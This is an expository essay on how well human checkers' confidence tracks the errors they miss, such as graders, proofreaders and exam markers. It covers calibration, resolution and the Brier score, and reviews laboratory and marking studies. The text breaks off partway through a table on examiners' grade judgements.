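# How well checkers' confidence tracks the errors they miss

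## What it means for a checker's confidence to be accurate

A checker is anyone who decides whether a piece of work is right, such as an exam grader, proofreader, peer reviewer, software inspector or diagnostician. All checkers miss some errors without knowing it, but they have a sense of how sure they are. Schools, journals and hospitals rely on that sense when they accept a confident verdict and send a doubtful one to a colleague, so it matters whether confidence tracks the missed errors. Psychologists have studied the match between confidence and accuracy for more than a century, mostly with quiz questions and faint images. Confidence can be accurate in several senses, and the same person can do well on one and badly on another.

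Suppose a grader reads an exam answer, finds nothing wrong and gives it a pass, meaning she marks it correct. When asked how sure she is, she says 90%.

A checker who says she is 90% confident could mean any of three things. She may mean that one verdict has a 90% chance of being right, which is item confidence. She may mean that there is a 90% chance she has found every error in a long proof or a whole script. Or she may mean that she found about 90% of the errors over the whole job, which is an overall estimate. Researchers often report any of these as "confidence" and compare the results, though even a checker who judged her own accuracy perfectly would give a different number for each.

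People may judge their confidence in a single answer differently from how they estimate their total number of correct answers. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) proposes that someone deciding whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants looks for a clue, such as which city has a team in the top football league, and bases their confidence on how well that clue usually works. When the same person estimates how many of the last fifty questions they got right, they think instead about how they have done on similar quizzes. The theory predicts a systematic gap between the two judgements, and the paper reports two experiments that confirmed it. The subjects were not checking anyone's work, but a grader might similarly judge one answer by looking at it and a day's marking by remembering other days.

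### Calibration, overconfidence and resolution

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are right at that level of confidence. If the grader passes a hundred answers with 90% confidence and ninety of them are right, she is calibrated at 90%. She is calibrated in general if the same holds at every level she uses. People mostly fall short of this on general-knowledge questions. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reported that people were typically right on about 75% of the answers they had rated at 90%, and wrong on about 20% of the answers they had called certain, even though they were confident enough in those answers to risk money on them.

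Overconfidence, a cruder measure, is average confidence minus the share of verdicts that are right. A negative figure means underconfidence. Because the measure uses averages, overconfidence on some verdicts can cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose a grader is 100% confident in half her passes and 60% confident in the other half, and is right on 80% of each. Her overconfidence score is zero, although her confidence is 20 points too high on the first half and 20 points too low on the second. The score also changes with the difficulty of the task. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, had people compare the distances of two lines from a central marker, and found underconfidence on the easy comparisons and overconfidence on the hard ones. An overconfidence score from one task is therefore weak evidence of how overconfident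 a person is in general.

Resolution is how well a person's confidence separates their right verdicts from their wrong ones, regardless of how confident they are overall. The word "reliability" can confuse anyone who reads across fields, because meteorologists use it to mean calibration, while Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, list it among the names for what they call sensitivity, which is resolution.

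The Brier score puts calibration and resolution into one number. Count a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtract that from the stated confidence, square the difference, and average over all the verdicts. Zero is perfect, and a person who says 50% every time gets 0.25. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out clearly:

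Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

To compute the parts, sort the N verdicts into groups by stated confidence. Group k holds n_k verdicts, all with confidence f_k, and a share c_k of them are right. The share right over all the verdicts is c. Then:

- calibration term = Σ (n_k / N) × (f_k − c_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (c_k − c)²
- uncertainty = c × (1 − c)

The calibration term is a penalty, so zero is best. Resolution is subtracted from the score, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the checker is right, not on its confidence.

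A grader can do well on one part and badly on another, as two invented graders show. Ada and Ben each pass ten answers, eight right and two wrong. Ada reports 80% confidence in every answer, while Ben reports 99% in the right ones and 90% in the wrong ones.

| | Ada | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 80% | 97% |
| Share of passes right | 80% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 17 points |
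| Calibration term | 0 | 0.162 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.160 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.162 |

Ada has perfect calibration but no resolution, so her confidence ratings wouldn't help a colleague choose which two of the ten to recheck. Ben is badly overconfident, but anyone who knew his habits could easily use his ratings to pick out both of the errors he missed. Their Brier scores are almost the same despite this difference, which is a good reason to distrust a study that reports only the total score.

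Ada's achievement is also easy. She needs to know how often she is right on average and then say so every time. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, a 2008 paper, notes that reliable forecasts are not difficult to produce if nobody asks for any resolution. Someone else can correct Ben's fault. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, explain that a statistician can in principle always correct calibration afterwards, but cannot improve resolution that way. Ben's readers can take "99%" as certainly right and "90%" as certainly wrong, but no such translation is possible for Ada because she always gives the same figure.

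This also settles a small point on which Fleming and Lau seem to me to be mistaken on their own terms, or would be if they applied their own formula.

Fleming and Lau describe a woman who gets 60% of quiz questions right, and who gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. By the formula, her resolution is at its maximum of 0.24, because every answer she rates at 90% is right and every answer she rates at 80% is wrong. Fleming and Lau write that her resolution is good but could be higher if she used more diverse ratings. However, spacing her two ratings further apart would change her calibration, not her resolution.

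Real people's scores are far from Ben's. Baranski and Petrusic remark that resolution scores and calibration terms above 0.10 are both rare. A real study would also need far more than ten verdicts, since luck alone can make a small group of verdicts look miscalibrated. Siegert warns of a related problem when there are nearly as many confidence levels as forecasts.

The other common measure of resolution is the area under a curve. Each point on the curve corresponds to a cut-off on the confidence scale, say 95%. The point's height is the share of right verdicts with confidence at or above the cut-off, and its horizontal position is the same share for wrong verdicts. Moving the cut-off down the scale traces the curve. The area under it is the chance that a randomly picked right verdict carries more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Ada scores 0.5, which is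 chance, and Ben scores 1.

Fleming and Lau prefer this area to a plain correlation between confidence and accuracy, because a correlation shifts when a person simply tends to give high ratings. But the area tends to rise when the task gets easier, so an expert could score higher than a novice just by being better at the job. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large sets of two-choice laboratory data, including several that correct for task performance, and concluded that none is perfect. Most also had poor test-retest reliability, which is a problem for an exam board that wants to identify graders with good resolution and rely on them next year.

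None of these measures of resolution works on an overall estimate. If a proofreader says he found 90% of the errors but found only 70%, his estimate is 20 points too high, but that gap does not show whether he overrates his work in general or cannot tell his correct verdicts from his incorrect ones.

### How common the errors are

Suppose a grader marks 200 answers, of which 40 are wrong. She catches half of the wrong answers (a detection rate of 50%) and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. She therefore rejects 20 wrong answers and 8 right ones, and passes 20 wrong answers and 152 right ones. Of the 172 answers she passes, 88% are right. The other 12% is the residual error rate.

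The next class is weaker, and 100 of its 200 answers are wrong. She grades exactly as before, but now she passes 95 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so only 66% of her passes are right. If she reports 88% confidence in every pass in both weeks, she is well calibrated in the first week and overconfident by more than twenty points in the second, even though her grading is no worse.

With b for the share of answers that are wrong, d for the detection rate and f for the share of right answers she rejects, the general rule is:

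share of passes that are right = (1 − b)(1 − f) / [(1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − d)]

The right level of confidence depends on b as much as on the checker's skill. A grader who passed everything without reading it would be right 80% of the time with the first class and 50% with the second, so high accuracy among passes can be due mostly to how often the students are right.

Her rejections rise from 28 to 55, which is a strong hint of the change. If she knew her detection rate and her rate of false rejections, she could work out the share of wrong answers from those counts. But her detection rate depends on the errors she missed, and she has no count of those.

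The weaker class should also make her more confident in her rejections, the opposite of its effect on her passes. With the first class 20 of 28 rejections are justified, or 71%, and with the second 50 of 55, or 91%. Pooling passes and rejections is therefore a mistake when measuring resolution. Suppose that with the first class she says 88% about every pass and 71% about every rejection. The area under her pooled curve is about 0.58, a little better than chance, though among her passes alone it is exactly 0.5. Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, draw a separate curve for each kind of response. In their field, people's confidence typically tracks accuracy less well when they report that something is absent. The curve for passes is the relevant one for studying missed errors.

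### The chance of having found them all

A proofreader reads a document of 300 sentences, ten of which contain one error each. He catches each error with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and never flags a good sentence. The chance that he catches all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

On average, the checker catches nine of the ten errors and passes 291 sentences, 290 of which are correct. He should therefore be more than 99% sure of a typical sentence he has passed, estimate that he found 90% of the errors, and be only 35% sure that no errors remain. If a longer document had twenty errors, he should be only 12% sure that he had caught them all. To be 90% sure of catching all ten errors, he would need a detection rate of about 99%.

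A detection rate alone cannot settle how sure he should be that no errors remain. The 35% figure rests on the weak assumption that he misses each error independently. If his lapses come together, because he either reads with care or hardly reads at all, the chance of a clean document is higher for the same average detection rate, reaching 90% in the extreme case where he catches all ten errors or none. Errors also differ in difficulty. If nine of the ten are obvious and he can never see the tenth, he still finds 90% of them but has no chance of finding them all.

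### The standard of truth

Every calculation so far assumes we know which verdicts were right. A study has to learn this from a source independent of the checker. Researchers can plant errors themselves, although the material may contain others they did not plant. They can wait for a later event, such as an autopsy or a software failure, to reveal errors, although many never come to light that way. Often they ask an expert and treat the expert's opinion as correct.

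Suppose the grader is 88% confident in each of the 172 passes, of which 152 were right. She is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose her confidence is judged against one expert's marks on the same answers. If the expert finds all 20 missed errors but also wrongly rejects 8 of the good answers, only 144 of her passes (84%) count as right, and she looks slightly overconfident. If he rejects no good answers but catches only 5 of the 20 errors, 167 (97%) count as right, and she looks underconfident by nine points. In that second case, a colleague who made the same passes with 97% confidence in each would look perfectly calibrated, even though he is wrong far more often than he thinks.

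The second case is more worrying, because the errors that one competent reader misses are likely to be the harder ones, and an expert who reads in the same way will tend to miss them too. The expert's mistakes also distort resolution. Random slips in the key cause some right verdicts to be marked wrong and some wrong ones to be marked right, which pulls the area under the curve towards 0.5. Shared habits can push it up, because a grader may feel sure where other graders would agree with her, whether or not they are correct.

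Adding more experts helps catch mistakes that individual experts make independently. But if they all trained the same way and all missed the same error, the answer key will still list that answer as correct.

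## Laboratory studies of why missed errors leave little trace

A checker has no memory of the errors she missed, so when she looks back on a job, she can count the ones she found but has to guess how many others there were. Psychologists have tested how well people make that guess, mostly with puzzles and faint images.

### Errors of omission

In 2005 Deanna Caputo and David Dunning published experiments on how much people know about what they have missed. Dunning later summarised them in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2011). In one experiment, participants played Boggle, searching for English words in a four-by-four grid of letters. They spent three minutes on each of three grids and then rated how well they had done. Some participants got grids with many more words than others, so the number they could miss varied a lot.

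On average, people thought they had missed 18 words but had actually missed 154. Their guesses did not reliably correlate with the number they had missed (r = −0.15).

Caputo and Dunning also estimated how much weight people gave to the words they had found and the words they had missed. They did this before and after showing people the full list of solutions.

| | Weight in rating of own ability | Weight in rating of own performance |
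| --- | --- | --- |
| Before: words found | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Before: words missed | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| After: words found | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| After: words missed | −0.29 | −0.23 |

A weight of zero means that, among people who had found equally many words, those who had missed more rated themselves no lower. Once they saw the list, people rated themselves lower and gave their misses some weight, though still less than their finds. The last figure in the table is somewhat uncertain, since Dunning reports it only as p < 0.06. In a follow-up experiment, students bet less money on beating another student at Boggle after they learned what they had missed.

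Suppose a proofreader underestimated his missed errors by the same factor, about eight and a half. If he found 20 errors and missed 17, he would think he had missed only 2, and would put his detection rate at 91% when it was really 54%.

Boggle is only a rough model of checking, because players miss many words they have never met. Dunning prints the solutions to one small grid, and they include "kop", "nim" and "fie". A player who does not know these words would not find them by taking more care, whereas a proofreader often misses a spelling mistake he would recognise at once if someone pointed to it. Some of the experiments used tasks closer to proofreading. Jarrett (2005), in *You can't be blamed for the unknown unknowns*, reports that Caputo and Dunning tested hundreds of students in all, on tasks that included spotting grammatical errors in a passage and finding an artist's name hidden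 in his paintings. The students judged themselves far more accurately after they had learned what they had missed.

In the experiment closest to peer review, Caputo and Dunning asked psychology graduate students from across the United States to criticise the methods of four studies by email and then rate their own critiques. They had planted flaws in the studies and varied the number. Students who missed more flaws did not rate themselves lower. When the students learned which flaws they had missed, they lowered their ratings of their skill in research methods, except for the skills they used in their own research. They may have known those skills better or been less willing to doubt them.

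Misses can also cluster in certain kinds of error, which makes the errors a person finds a poor sample of the ones she misses. Dunning describes a study by Watts, Rush and Wright (2009) in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a video of themselves with an instructor. On average, the students saw about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors saw more than six. The students recognised 92% of the glove mistakes that the instructors saw, but only 15% of those with swabs and 24% of those with cleaning solution. A student who judged her checking by the glove mistakes would have thought it nearly perfect. The instructors may also have missed some mistakes, in which case the students' true rates were lower.

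### Judging that nothing is there

Boggle players estimate what they missed over a whole task, while a grader who passes an answer judges only that this one answer contains no error. Vision researchers have studied a similar but simpler judgement. They show people a screen of visual noise that may contain a faint pattern, ask whether the pattern is there, and then ask how sure they are.

Mazor and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind online with 105 participants. A patch of noise, with or without a striped pattern, appeared for 50 milliseconds before a second image covered it to stop people from seeing it clearly. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 1 by resizing a circle. They answered correctly about 76% of the time.

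Participants' confidence was 0.20 higher on average when they reported stripes than when they reported only noise. It also separated right from wrong answers better when they reported stripes. The area under the curve was 0.75 for reports of stripes and 0.68 for reports of noise, both well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

This experiment suggests that a checker's confidence may be a weaker guide to which of her passes are wrong. It does not explain why she would feel too sure of a pass, because participants were less confident when they judged something absent than when they judged it present.

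Mazor, Friston and Fleming (2020), in *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli*, trace the difference to the evidence itself, because a viewer can have evidence that a target is present but none that it is absent. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, makes this explanation more precise. Each look at the screen yields a number for how strongly it suggests stripes, and the viewer answers "present" if the number exceeds a cut-off. The further the number is from the cut-off, the surer she feels. The numbers are higher on average when there are stripes, but also more spread out, because some patterns come through more clearly than others. A very high number is therefore strong evidence of stripes, while a low number is much weaker evidence of their absence, because a pattern that barely came through can produce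 the same number as an empty screen.

Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, simulates this with a signal that gets through better on some trials than on others. If the simulated viewer cannot tell which trials are which, her confidence in absence is lower and less accurate than her confidence in presence. If she can tell, she can adjust her cut-off for each trial, and the difference disappears.

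Real viewers seem to know about some of their own lapses. Kanai, Walsh and Tseng (2010) made targets hard to see either by covering them with a second image or by using the attentional blink, in which people miss a target because it comes too soon after another one they were attending to. People's confidence in "nothing there" separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance with the attentional blink, but not when a second image covered the target. Mazor's explanation is that people can notice when their attention slips, but not when their eyes fail to pick something up. However, confidence can still do better than chance when the target is covered, as with the 0.68 above.

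The distinction may matter a lot for a checker. A grader who realises that her mind wandered on the last page can reread it. But if she doesn't know that a certain formula fails for negative numbers, she won't feel that she has missed anything when she reads the answer.

### "I would have noticed one"

Mazor gives the example of a shopper who wants a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. She smells nothing and concludes that the shop has none. Then she sniffs a mandarin to check that her nose is working. She can smell it, so she becomes more confident that there are no durians. She learned only about her nose, but her conclusion depended on the belief that she would have smelled a durian if there had been one.

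In *Confidence in absence as confidence in counterfactual visibility*, Schipper and Mazor tested whether people's confidence that a target is absent follows their beliefs about how visible it would have been, even when those beliefs are wrong. They varied the size of the display, because a larger display made targets harder to see while people thought it made them easier to see. In their first experiment, 214 people looked for a letter in flickering noise, and on some trials the same image appeared larger, with bigger pixels. People detected the letter slightly better in the small version. When asked afterwards, however, 92 said that small letters were harder to detect, 38 said that large ones were, and 85 saw no difference.

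People were more confident with the small display when they correctly reported a letter (0.83 against 0.80), in line with how well they could see, but more confident with the large one when they correctly reported that there was no letter (0.78 against 0.76). In the second experiment, 138 people gave their confidence before the image appeared, and they expected to do better with large displays. Their confidence that there was no letter was again higher with the large display (0.81 against 0.79).

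These differences are tiny, and the theory fits the group averages better than it fits individual results. In the second experiment, the people who expected the largest benefit from large displays did not show a larger effect on their confidence in absence. Schipper and Mazor also fitted a mathematical model to each person's answers and response times. The model's estimate of each person's belief about size correlated weakly with the effect on that person's confidence in absence, but the model wrongly predicted that people would be more confident of absence in the small display. The experiments are good evidence that confidence in absence can change in the opposite direction from actual visibility, but weaker evidence that each person's own belief causes the change.

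Nobody in these experiments was checking work, so applying the results to graders is an inference. When a grader passes an answer because she noticed no error, her confidence has to rest partly on the belief that she would have noticed an error if there had been one. The grader described earlier caught half of the wrong answers in her first class and was right on 88% of her passes. If she believed that she caught 90% of the wrong answers, the formula for passes would put her confidence at 97%, which is nine points too high, even if she had misread nothing about the answers she passed.

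If she applied that belief equally to every answer, she, like Ada, would have no resolution among her passes. To be less confident in the passes that are wrong, she would need some idea of which answers contain errors she tends to miss.

The belief can change with experience. Schipper and Mazor's participants received feedback, and the effect of size on their confidence in absence shrank over the four blocks of 16 trials. A grader rarely gets feedback on the errors she misses, but an exam board could provide some by planting an answer with a known error in the pile and telling her whether she caught it.

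People make sensible allowances for an incomplete search when they can easily see that it was incomplete. In *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, Men and Schütz (2025) had people search two displays for a small target and then choose the answer they trusted more. People tended to choose their answers on the smaller displays, where they would have left less unsearched, and the answers they chose were better. By analogy, a proofreader should know to doubt a chapter he skipped, but he would find it much harder to doubt one he read normally.

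### Cues that raise confidence without raising accuracy

Size is one misleading cue, something that makes people feel surer without making them more accurate. Schipper and Mazor took the idea from research on memory, which found that people expect to remember words better when the print is larger. Larger print may feel easier to take in, or people may simply believe that it helps. For either reason, a grader who reads a neatly typed answer after a page of bad handwriting might feel that any error in the typed one would have stood out. But predicting whether one will remember a word differs greatly from judging an argument, so the font-size effect is only a reason to test whether this happens.

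Speed is another possible cue. Across the experiments by Mazor and colleagues, people who gave one kind of answer faster than the other also tended to be more confident in it, but the difference in speed had no reliable link with the difference in resolution. A checker who passes an answer quickly may therefore feel sure of it without being any better at telling her good passes from her bad ones. In real checking, spending longer might also raise confidence, since an hour spent on a proof can feel thorough. The experiments on faint images can't test this because each answer takes only a second or two.

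A little general knowledge can make people feel that they know something specific. Dunning describes a survey in which Paulhus and colleagues asked people about 150 topics, 30 of them made up. People claimed some knowledge of 44% of the real topics and about 25% of the invented ones. In Graeff (2003), people more readily claimed to know the invented Barjolet cheeses and Yamijitsu stereos than the equally fictional Thompson drill bits. For the cheeses and stereos, they could draw on what they knew about French cheese and Japanese electronics. Dunning thinks people need some minimum knowledge before they overestimate themselves in this way, since hardly anyone with no medical training would offer to perform heart surgery. The risk is therefore greatest for a reviewer who knows enough about a neighbouring field to follow a paper but not enough to see what is wrong with it.

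More checking helps with some of these problems and not with others. Koriat (2018) distinguishes between drawing an unrepresentative sample of information and relying on information that is itself misleading. A reviewer who has read only the strongest parts of a paper can fix the first problem by reading the rest. But if the whole argument rests on a plausible false assumption, she could read it five times and become more confident each time.

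Koriat proposed in earlier work that people base their confidence partly on self-consistency, or how well the considerations that come to mind agree. *Known Unknowns* (2015) notes that people become overconfident when they give such cues too much weight, and proposes that they also consider specific evidence they know they lack. A reviewer who sees that a paper omits its raw data can lower her confidence, but she cannot do this for a flaw she has not thought of.

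A proofreader who reads a missing "the" as though it were there is probably like a listener who hears a tone as continuous when a burst of noise covers a break in it. *Confidence in auditory perceptual completion* reports that listeners did not know they were filling anything in. In vision, by contrast, people can see that something is missing when one object partly hides another, and *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* links that awareness to their confidence.

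### From faint images to arguments and proofs

The presence and absence results would matter more for checking if they applied to every kind of absence. Mazor and colleagues expected them to, and ran six further experiments, most with 106 participants, in which people told two images apart. One image in each pair had a feature that the other lacked, or broke an expectation that the other met.

| Pair | Extra confidence in the first | Area under curve, first and second | Was resolution better for the first? |
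| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q and O | 0.11 | 0.72, 0.68 | No more than a simple model predicts |
| C and O | 0.05 | 0.70, 0.75 | No, it was worse |
| Tilted and vertical line | 0.12 | 0.76, 0.73 | Unclear |
| Curved and straight line | 0.12 | 0.76, 0.75 | No |
| Cube seen from below and from above | 0.00 | 0.75, 0.72 | Unclear |
| Reversed and normal N | −0.04 | 0.71, 0.71 | No |

In the first four pairs, people were more confident when they reported the feature than when they reported its absence, but there was no matching gap in resolution. The researchers had registered their prediction in advance, and none of the six experiments clearly confirmed it. They conclude that the gap is probably limited to concrete things in a definite place, like the stripes. They are not certain, because all six experiments hid the images by covering them, and other methods might give different results.

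Memory research gives some support to a wider reading. People are poor at judging whether they are right when they say a word was *not* on a list they studied earlier, and this task doesn't involve searching a screen. But remembering a word list is very different from checking a proof.

On the narrow reading, the results might apply to a misplaced comma or a wrong digit, which are present on the page. But many serious errors are omissions, such as a proof that never deals with the case n = 0, or an experiment without a control group. A checker will notice an omission more easily if she knows exactly what should be there. Mazor points out that a missing J is obvious between I and K, but much less so when the letters are in no particular order. Similarly, a checker with a list of the required cases can look for each one, while a checker without a list has to think of the missing case herself.

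Checkers sometimes pass work without relying much on "I would have noticed". A grader who solves the problem herself and gets the student's answer has positive evidence that it is right. Work by Meuwese and colleagues (2014) hints that such evidence could help. People judged their own accuracy better when they sorted objects into categories than when they reported whether an object was there. The difference came from trials on which the target was absent. When sorting, people saw some other object instead, which gave them positive evidence for their answer.

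To test whether the gap exists for proofs, researchers would have to give people many short proofs, some with one planted flaw, and record their confidence in each verdict. Confidence would have to distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones less well when people pass a proof than when they reject one, and the difference would have to be larger than a simple model with the same pass rate would predict. The flaws should include both false steps and missing cases, because under the narrow reading a gap could appear only for false steps.

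To test readers' belief that they would have noticed a flaw, the researchers would also have to find a feature, perhaps numbered steps or larger type, that readers expect to make flaws easier to spot but that does not. If the feature made readers more confident when they correctly passed a proof but left their detection rate unchanged, Schipper and Mazor's result would extend to proofs.

Such a study would take a lot of time. Mazor and colleagues analysed about 80 verdicts per person, which participants could give in under 15 minutes. At five minutes a proof, 80 verdicts would take nearly seven hours, and researchers would learn almost nothing about the resolution of a reader who wrongly passed only one or two proofs in that time.

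## Proofreading and exam marking with known errors

Proofreading is easier to study than checking proofs, because a researcher can plant many errors in a passage that takes only a few minutes to read. In *Metacognition and proofreading*, Hargis, Yue and colleagues (2016) tested 31 students (average age 20) and 31 older people (average age 78). Each person read two passages of about 240 words, on topics such as elephants and London's Albert Bridge. Each passage contained 16 planted errors: four misspelt short words, four misspelt long words, four homophones such as "there" for "their", and four mistakes in verb tense or agreement. People had three minutes to circle the errors. They predicted beforehand what percentage they would find, and estimated immediately afterwards what percentage they had found.

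On average, participants predicted they would find 65% of the errors, found 53%, and afterwards estimated they had found 66%. The two age groups did not differ reliably in how many errors they found or in how far off their estimates were.

### Why reading the passage did not correct the estimate

A reader who has just finished can see the errors she circled, so she knows roughly how many she found. To turn that into a percentage, she also needs the total. The researchers described the kinds of error to expect but did not report telling readers how many there were. The average reader found about 8.5 errors. If she thought that was 66% of them, she was assuming a total of 13 and believed she had missed 4.5, when she had missed 7.5. Like the Boggle players, she had no memory of the ones she missed, so reading the passage gave her little reason to lower her prediction.

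Other explanations are possible. People had made their prediction only minutes earlier and may have repeated it, and every group that gave an estimate afterwards had made a prediction first. Some may also have circled correct words and counted them as finds, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened. Telling half the readers that there are 16 errors would help test whether the main difficulty is guessing the total. If it is, those readers should be nearly right, because they would only have to count their circles.

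People did no better at judging themselves on the second passage than on the first. Hargis and colleagues suggest that people may need feedback, or more than two attempts, to improve. They contrast their result with a memory experiment by Dunlosky and Hertzog (2000), where they say people's judgements improved with practice. However, McGillivray and Castel (2011) say the same experiment showed no great improvement in the accuracy of overall predictions, so the two results may not be far apart. The case for feedback is better than the case for practice, because Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that feedback on people's own performance reduced their overconfidence.

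### How far off individual proofreaders were

The paper also gives "calibration" scores of 20.5 for the younger group and 22.1 for the older one, and describes them as the estimated score minus the actual score. That description can't be quite right, because subtraction would give an average of about 12, not 21. Predictions were 11 points too high on average, and later estimates were 12 points too high. The scores make sense if the researchers ignored the sign of each difference, counting an estimate 20 points too low the same as one 20 points too high.

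On that reading, people's estimates were off by an average of about 21 points in one direction or the other. Given that the average overconfidence was 12 points, overestimates must have contributed about 16.5 of the 21 points and underestimates about 4.8. If the two kinds of mistake were of similar size, nearly a quarter of the estimates were too low. Subtracting 12 points from every proofreader's estimate would therefore make some estimates less accurate.

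The paper does not report a correlation between people's estimates and the share of errors they found, but its figures allow a rough test of whether the better proofreaders knew that they were better. The share found had a standard deviation of about 20 points across people. If those shares followed a bell curve and everyone had said "65%", the estimates would have been off by about 19 points on average. People's own estimates were off by an average of 21. An editor would therefore have learned no more from each person's estimate than from assuming 65% for everyone. People might still have had some idea of how they compared with others, but used the percentage scale so differently that this did not make their estimates more accurate.

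The errors also differed in difficulty. People found about 71% of the misspelt short words, 59% of the wrong homophones, a little under half of the misspelt long words, and 38% of the mistakes in tense or agreement. (The middle two figures may be off by two or three points, because the younger group's results for one passage do not add up to the printed total.) Someone who applied an estimate of 66% to every kind of error would be slightly underconfident about short words and overconfident by 28 points about tense and agreement. The researchers asked people only about the whole passage, but suggest asking about each kind of error in future.

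Older people who said they were more motivated found more errors (r = 0.53), but motivation had no reliable link with calibration in either group. In a follow-up, 31 more students read the passages on a screen and found fewer errors than the students who had used paper, but their calibration was no different.

Like the proofreader of 300 sentences, these readers had good reason to trust nearly every word they left uncircled. The average reader found only 53% of the errors, but if nobody circled a correct word, that reader could rightly be 97% sure that any given uncircled word was correct. A reader who feels sure of each line may wrongly take that as evidence that she has caught most of the errors.

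These passages were written by other people and had an error in about one word in fifteen, and everyone checking them knew there were errors to find. An author checking her own draft knows what she meant to say, so she may more easily read a missing word as though it were there. If so, she might miss more errors than a stranger without feeling any less sure, but this experiment cannot test that.

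### Exam markers' confidence in a whole batch

Unlike a proofreader, an exam marker gives a number, which researchers count as wrong if it differs from a reference mark. In *The 'Marking Expertise' projects*, Suto and Nádas studied the marking of maths and physics GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. For each subject they recruited six experts, who had taught the subject and marked exams, and six graduates with a relevant degree who had done neither. A principal examiner, the senior examiner for the exam paper, supplied the reference marks.

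The markers first marked a practice batch of 15 answers to each question at home. The principal examiner then gave them feedback at a meeting, after which they marked a main batch of 50 answers to each question without feedback. There were 20 maths questions and 13 physics questions, so each maths marker marked 1,000 answers in the main batch and each physics marker 650.

The researchers asked the markers how accurately they felt they had marked the practice batch, once before the meeting and again after it, and later asked the same about the main batch. The markers chose from "very inaccurately", "inaccurately", "no idea", "accurately" and "very accurately", which the researchers scored from 1 to 5. These scores can show whether the more confident markers were also more accurate, but not whether anyone was overconfident, because the scale doesn't define what percentage of correct marks counts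 as "accurately". The middle option is a problem even for comparing markers, because someone who answers "no idea" isn't claiming to have marked moderately well.

In maths, the correlations between confidence and accuracy ranged from −0.47 to 0.46, and none was statistically significant. In physics, the experts who were more confident about the main batch had agreed with the principal examiner more often (r = 0.83). Physics graduates who were more confident about the practice batch after the meeting had agreed with the principal examiner less often (r = −0.81). Suto and Nádas concluded that a marker's confidence is generally a poor predictor of accuracy.

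They may be right, but groups of six are too small to show it. With six people, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 or below about -0.81 to be significant, so the study would usually have missed a true correlation of 0.5. The significant results are nearly as uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval around 0.83 runs from about 0.06 to 0.98. Four groups each answered three questionnaires, which makes twelve tests. If there were no link and the tests were independent, two or more would still be significant about 12% of the time. The two significant results also point in opposite directions, so I would not build a theory on them.

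The maths experts' confidence ratings also varied little, which left little to correlate with accuracy. Before the meeting their average rating was 4.67 out of 5, so at least four of the six chose "very accurately", and their ratings could not reflect any differences in accuracy among those four. The maths graduates started much lower, at 3.17, and rose to about 4.2 after the main batch, though they marked about as accurately as the experts throughout. The initial difference in confidence would therefore have misled anyone who used it to decide whose marking to check.

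### One examiner's marks as the truth

All of these correlations use the principal examiner's mark as the correct one. Exam boards do the same when they monitor live marking. They mix in "seed" scripts, which already have an agreed mark, and check whether each marker gives the same mark without knowing the agreed one. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* points out that exam boards using this procedure implicitly treat the senior examiner's marks as absolutely correct.

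Treating the principal examiner's mark as correct does little harm for many maths answers, but it is harder to defend for essays. Ofqual (2019), England's exams regulator, describes an essay on the border between "clear" and "detailed" knowledge that some examiners give 7 marks and others 8, and it sees no good reason to call the 8 an error. A marker confident in her 8 would look overconfident merely because the principal examiner had chosen 7.

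Shared habits could also help produce a correlation like the one among the physics experts. Experts who naturally read the mark scheme the same way as the principal examiner would probably notice this at the meeting, feel more confident afterwards, and agree with the examiner more often on the main batch.

### The larger follow-up

Suto and Nádas knew that their groups were small and began a second project with more than eighty markers, in biology and business studies, with longer questionnaires about how markers judged their own work. *Towards a new model of marking accuracy* (Suto and Nádas, 2008) reports the biology markers' accuracy but not their confidence. Forty-two markers, from experienced examiners to people without a degree, each marked 50 answers to each of 23 questions. On average, the experienced examiners gave exactly the same mark as the principal examiner 94% of the time,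 and the people without degrees did so 87% of the time.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of question. All five groups were almost perfect on the 13 questions that only required them to match or look for something simple, such as a single letter or number. They did less well on the other ten, where they had to evaluate what the candidate had written. An exam board looking for wrong marks would therefore benefit from knowing which answers a marker was unsure about, even if that didn't show which marker was best.

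The maths and physics study could not provide that information, because it asked each marker about a whole batch. If all the markers were equally accurate overall, and each correctly doubted her marking of the two hardest questions, they would know where their mistakes were likely to be, but the correlation across markers would not show it. The researchers nevertheless concluded that examiners, especially in maths, cannot tell which questions need discussion at a meeting. Their results do not support this, because they had not asked about individual questions.

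### Confidence in single grades

In *How accurate are examiners' judgments of script quality?*, Gill and Bramley (2008) gave senior examiners pairs of exam scripts with all the marks removed. The scripts came from A-level History and Physics, which students usually take at 18. The examiners quickly judged what grade each script deserved and which of the two was better, without re-marking either. They rated themselves "not confident", "fairly confident" or "very confident" in each judgement. A grade judgement counted as right if it matched the script's original grade, and a comparison counted as right if it matched the order of the pair's original marks.

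| Share of judgements that were right | Not confident | Fairly confident | Very confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade, History | 23% | 34% | 52% |
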